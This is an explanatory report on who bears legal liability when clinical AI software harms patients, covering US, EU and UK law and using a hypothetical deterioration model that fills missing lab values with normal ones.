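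| **Hospital** | Purchase, connections, thresholds, observation policy | How the model performs on its own patients | Take reasonable care over equipment and policies; answer for its employees' negligence |
| **Clinician** | The care of one patient | The patient's condition and whatever the screen shows | Act as a reasonable clinician would in the same position |

The developer and the vendor are often one company, as with Epic's sepsis model. When they are separate, a fault can arise in the connection between their products. For example, if the vendor renames a field and the developer's model stops receiving that data, each company can show that its own product works as designed.

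The people closest to the patient have the least chance of finding such a fault. In the invented hospital, it causes 48 extra missed alerts a year. If 200 nurses share the work equally, each meets one about every four years, and it looks like an ordinary case of a patient getting worse. The hospital has all 48 in its records. A developer whose model has the same fault in 100 similar hospitals could find 4,800 a year if it collected their results.

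### "The clinician decides"

Contracts often shift responsibility from the vendor to the hospital. A vendor may state that its software supports rather than replaces clinical judgement. The contract may then cap the vendor's liability and require the hospital to check every output and reimburse the vendor for patients' claims. Koppel and Kreda described such "hold harmless" clauses in the medical journal JAMA in 2009. They found that record-system vendors could escape nearly all liability even when their products had contributed to harm. Contracts vary, and many hospitals have probably negotiated better terms since.

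A hospital's contract with an AI vendor does not stop a patient from suing the vendor, because the patient never signed it, but it does determine who pays in the end. If a court orders the vendor to pay a patient $2 million, a reimbursement clause can require the hospital to cover the full amount. The vendor, which could fix the fault, then loses a reason to do so.

Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, American courts usually let a drug or device maker meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. This makes sense for a drug's known side effect, which a doctor can weigh against the benefit, but less sense for a default value that matters mainly to whoever installs the software. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a surgical robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it. The same reasoning would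 suit a prediction model.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the nurse's position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

There is still a good case for holding clinicians responsible. They can examine the patient, and they are often the last people able to stop a mistake. The Nevada nurse who refused to give a dialysis patient a large dose of fluid did so because he could see the patient's catheter. If the law excused everyone who followed the software's advice, staff would have less reason to check that advice against the patient, and only those who departed from it would face a legal risk. Patients also benefit from having an identifiable person who owes them a duty.

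This argument justifies holding clinicians responsible for what they could have noticed. If the man had been gasping when the nurse looked in at 2 am, a low score would be a poor excuse for leaving him. But she could not have discovered at the bedside, however careful she was, that the software had filled in a missing lactate result with a normal value. A general instruction to be careful would not help much either, since automation bias affected even doctors trained to evaluate AI output.

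### When US law treats the software as a medical device

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Guidance from the FDA (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
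3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The January 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's enforcement of the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider. The agency issued the revision on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

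The FDA still regulates software that warns of urgent events. It does not intend to enforce the rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the agency would regulate it as a device. It also treats sepsis alerts as devices, along with software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of deterioration. The invented hospital's model, which recalculates a risk score every hour, would almost certainly be a device too.

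A language-model assistant is more likely to be exempt. The FDA lists patient summaries and discharge papers among the functions that can fall outside its rules, so the tool that left out the 71-year-old's bleeding ulcer might never have needed FDA review. An agent that ordered a blood thinner itself would probably fail the third condition, because it would be acting in place of the professional.

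For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that it show users any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. The man's doctor and nurse would have had the information they needed if the software had displayed "lactate missing, normal value assumed". But this advice is for developers who want the exemption, and FDA guidance is not binding.

Enforcement has also lagged behind the guidance. The FDA was listing sepsis alerts as devices in 2022, but it did not authorise its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis until April 2024. By then hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis model, which had no FDA authorisation.

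Regulating an AI assistant as a medical device does not entitle an injured patient to compensation, because only the government can enforce the federal device statute. Device status can even block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval bars most state-law claims about a device's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let claims proceed over a device that the FDA cleared because it resembled an existing one. Most AI devices have reached the market by this easier route, so patients can usually still sue their makers.

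### The disclosure rule and its withdrawal

A second federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic record systems. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known limits, its training data, and how the developer validated it.

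ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, along with the requirement for model cards. The final rule, known as HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, but it still ends the model card requirement. That change takes effect on 28 December 2026, as does most of the rule, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will also no longer have to review and update their risk management for these tools as a condition of certification.

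ONC's reasons for removing the cards were that clinicians rarely opened them, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. The first point is fair, since a nurse on a night shift does not read about validation methods. But most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards were mainly read by the hospital staff who choose and check software. Someone on the hypothetical hospital's purchasing committee could have read how the developer tested its model and asked what happened to incomplete records.

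From 28 December, a hospital will get such facts only if its contract requires them. Until then, it can save copies of the cards for the tools it already uses. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into purchase agreements and asking for them again with every update. A large health system can insist on that, but a small hospital has much less bargaining power against a vendor with over two-fifths of the market.

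Nonalgorithmic notes that the rule against discrimination is now the only federal minimum for tools outside the FDA's review. The rule protects patients on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, but not on whether they were transferred. A hospital could therefore comply fully and still miss a fault that affects transferred patients.

### Negligence and product liability in US courts

An injured American patient mainly relies on state law. In a *negligence* claim, the patient must show that someone breached a duty of care owed to them and that the breach caused their injury. Hospitals owe patients such a duty directly, and they also answer for their employees. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a hospital must use reasonable care to maintain safe equipment and to adopt and enforce adequate policies. A policy of checking low-scoring patients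 every six hours would fall within that duty.

*Product liability* concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. For a design defect, many states require evidence of a safer alternative that the maker could reasonably have used. Such an alternative is easy to describe here, since the software could have shown "not enough information".

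The harder problem is persuading a court that software is a product at all. The decisions point in different directions:

- In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a reference book and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software which fails to do its job might be one.
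- *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a risk score that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The appeals court held that it was not a product under that state's law, partly because nobody distributed it commercially.
- In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), an appeals court allowed a claim that the design of hospital ordering software had misled a doctor.
- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge let claims about the design of a chatbot go ahead as product liability claims.

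A commercial deterioration model is more like the software in *Lowe* than the score in *Rodgers*, so the patient has a reasonable argument. The developer would reply that its model, like the mushroom book, only supplied information.

A company can owe more in damages if it knew its product was faulty. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a software fault in a heart monitor caused a catheter to overheat during surgery and burn a patient's heart so that he needed a transplant. A Washington appeals court upheld punitive damages against the manufacturer, which had known about the fault for years. The evidence that it knew came from its own files, which a patient normally sees only after suing.

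None of these cases decided who is liable when flawed training data leads a hospital model to miss a patient. Many malpractice claims end in private settlements, which set no precedent and seldom reveal what went wrong.

### The Texas settlement over accuracy claims

A state can also act against a developer for what the developer tells hospitals. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' records and drafted notes. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024).

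In its advertising, Pieces Technologies put its rate of critical hallucinations below 0.001% and its rate of severe ones below one in 100,000, which is the same limit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The Texas attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied this, paid nothing, and signed what Healthcare Dive describes as an assurance of voluntary compliance.

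No hospital could have checked the claim by itself. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 outputs with no severe hallucinations, each reviewed by someone able to recognise one. A buyer given such a figure has to ask how the company counted hallucinations.

The agreement placed stricter requirements on the company's future marketing. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes that states can regulate AI without passing new laws, which is true of sales claims. But no court decided whether the figures were false, and the settlement compensated no patient. If the hypothetical developer had advertised a sensitivity of 65% without mentioning that it had tested only complete records, a state could pursue it in the same way, but the man on dialysis would still need his own lawsuit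 to seek compensation.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates the data used to train high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices and software for emergency patient triage. Developers of these systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for gaps in the data, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it keep logs. Hospitals must monitor the system, make sure that the input data they control are suitable, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

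Those duties closely fit the transfer fault, but they do not yet apply. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU's existing device rules continue to apply in the meantime. The Act does not give injured patients a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

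Injured patients in the EU can claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product however the customer obtains it, which avoids the American dispute over whether software counts as one. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. It also remains liable for defects that arise from later updates within its control, and no contract can exclude its liability to the injured person.

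The patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes each easier to establish:

- **Disclosure.** Once he presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Breach of safety rules.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
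- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

The AI Act's delay matters to patients because of the second rule. Until the Act's data requirements apply, a patient cannot use a breach of them to establish a defect and has to rely on the device rules.

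The directive also covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older software stays under the 1985 directive unless it is later changed substantially enough to count as new. A hospital's ordinary negligence falls under national law, not the directive. In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak here, because a developer could have found the fault by deleting some blood results.

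### United Kingdom

An injured patient has to use current British law, although it is about to change. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under device rules from 2002. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents.

The MHRA set up a National Commission to advise on AI. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so that figure does not measure public opinion. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* summarises the main finding as a need for significant reform but not a complete overhaul, and identifies liability as an area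 of concern.

The Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted them all on 6 October (Bone, 2026, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*). On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate AI devices. This phase will concentrate on monitoring devices after they reach the market (Health Research Authority, 2026, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*). Accepting a recommendation does not create a right to compensation, so a patient's legal position has not yet changed.

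In England, a patient would normally sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital. The trust is liable for its staff's negligence, and a national scheme pays the damages, so a nurse rarely pays personally. The trust can then try to recover some of the money from the vendor. A patient who sues the vendor directly is less certain to succeed. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software. England's mandatory clinical safety standards could also help the patient, because they require both the manufacturer and the trust to keep a record of known hazards.

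### What the transferred patient would have to prove

Suppose the man with the infected gallbladder decides to sue. His first difficulty is finding out that a model was involved. He never saw the nurses' screens, and the screens did not show that the score had set how often the nurses checked him. Even if he finds out, most of the evidence belongs to the people he is suing.

| He has to show | Record he needs | Who holds it |
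|---|---|---|
| **His earlier results were abnormal** | Laboratory report and its paper copy | Both hospitals |
| **The model used normal values instead** | Log of the inputs at the time | Hospital or vendor |
| **With the real results, it would have sent an alert** | The same version of the model | Developer |
| **Someone should have found the fault** | Test reports, hazard log, earlier complaints | Developer, vendor and hospital |
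| **An alert would have changed his care** | Observation times and responses to other alerts | Hospital |
| **Earlier treatment would have saved his kidneys** | Medical record and an expert's opinion | Hospital; an expert he pays |

The paper copy is the easiest record to obtain, and it implicates the doctor, who read about the high lactate and low platelets on the evening the patient arrived. A lawyer could argue that any doctor who had seen those results should have ordered hourly checks, whatever the score. A jury might reasonably agree and assign the doctor part of the blame. But ending the case there would leave the default value in the software.

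An injured patient may be unable to obtain other records. Many American states keep the work of hospital review committees out of court, and federal law protects reports made to patient safety organisations, including voluntary schemes such as ECRI's. These protections are meant to encourage staff to report mistakes honestly, but they may also prevent the patient from ever learning as much about his case as the people who investigated it.

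With the input log and the model, the patient could prove the middle steps well by showing that his real results would have taken his score past the alert threshold. His claim against the hospital would be strong because the hospital used the score to reduce observations without first running a test that takes only days. Against the developer, he could cite the unsafe default and a validation study that excluded patients like him. In the EU, his evidence about the default might be enough for a court to presume a defect.

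#### Proving that the delay caused the injury

The last step, proving that the delay caused the injury, is the hardest. In the example, the delay did cause the patient's kidney failure, but a court cannot know that. Courts in England and many American states ask whether earlier treatment would more likely than not have prevented the injury, a test that can leave a whole group of patients without compensation.

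Suppose the fault delays treatment for all 48 of the extra missed patients in a year. Thirty of them suffer organ failure or die, and 12 of the 30 would have escaped this with prompt treatment. Nobody can tell which 12. Each of the 30 can show only a 12/30, or 40%, chance that the delay made the difference. With losses of $1 million each:

- **More likely than not:** 40% is below 50%, so nobody is paid
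- **Payment for the lost chance:** 30 × 0.40 × $1 million = $12 million

The fault caused $12 million of harm, so only the second method gives the right amount. It would also prevent excessive awards. If only 20 patients had been injured, with the same 12 avoidable cases, there would be a 60% chance that each patient's injury was avoidable, and the ordinary test would award $20 million. Some American states allow claims for a lost chance in medical cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), Britain's highest court rejected such a claim from a patient whose doctor had delayed a cancer diagnosis.

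### Proposed remedies

#### Mandatory reporting

American hospitals already have to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and manufacturers have similar duties. Extending these duties to software exempt from FDA review, such as tools that write summaries, would help regulators connect single cases at 30 hospitals, which no individual patient can do. But staff can report only what they recognise, and in the invented case the hospital's committee blamed the man's illness. The duty would work better if it also covered faults that a hospital finds in its own data, such as a field that has stopped reaching the model, even if no one was hurt.

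#### Access to logs

A law could require hospitals to keep each score, its inputs and any values the software filled in, and to give patients the entries about themselves. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short, because a claimant under the new Product Liability Directive generally has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and who was responsible.

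A Medicare pilot uses AI to help decide whether to cover certain treatments. According to Nonalgorithmic, the pilot's records show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. So the reviewers reversed about 58% of the cases that the AI had not approved (22/38). A campaign group had to sue to obtain the records. They concern payment decisions, not bedside care, but outsiders could not have calculated the reversal rate without them.

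Vendors may object that logs expose trade secrets, but a patient's own inputs and score reveal little about how a model works, and a court can let an expert examine the rest in confidence. Storing logs costs much less than a lawsuit. Of the four remedies, logging has the best case for coming first, because reports, lawsuits and compensation claims all benefit from a record of what the software did.

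#### Shared liability

Courts can hold several parties liable for the same injury, and how they divide that liability affects how much the patient recovers if one party cannot pay. Suppose a jury awards $2 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the hospital and 10% to the doctor, but the developer is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the patient gets $1 million. If each is liable for the whole sum, the patient can collect all of it from the hospital, which then bears the developer's share.

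The second rule protects the patient and gives hospitals a strong reason to choose solvent, careful suppliers. But it is harsh on a small hospital that could not see the training data. A fairer version would ban contracts that make hospitals reimburse developers for faults in the developers' own data or design, and require developers to carry insurance. Developers would raise their prices to cover these costs, and some small companies might leave the market.

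#### No-fault compensation

New Zealand compensates people for injuries from medical treatment whether or not anyone was careless, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. The United States has a narrower scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. Under a similar scheme for clinical AI, the man would not have to prove that anyone should have found the fault. He would still have to show that the software delayed his treatment and that the delay injured him, so he would need the log.

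Such a scheme could pay more patients, faster and with less spent on lawyers, though usually less than a court would award. The main objection is that it weakens the incentive to prevent the next injury, but the way it is funded can preserve part of that incentive. If the fault at the invented hospital injures six patients a year and each receives $500,000, the cost is $3 million, or $150 for each of the 20,000 admissions. A flat charge would spread that cost across all hospitals, whether or not they test their software. If the developer were charged according to its own record, it would pay the $3 million a year itself and could avoid the charge by removing the default value.
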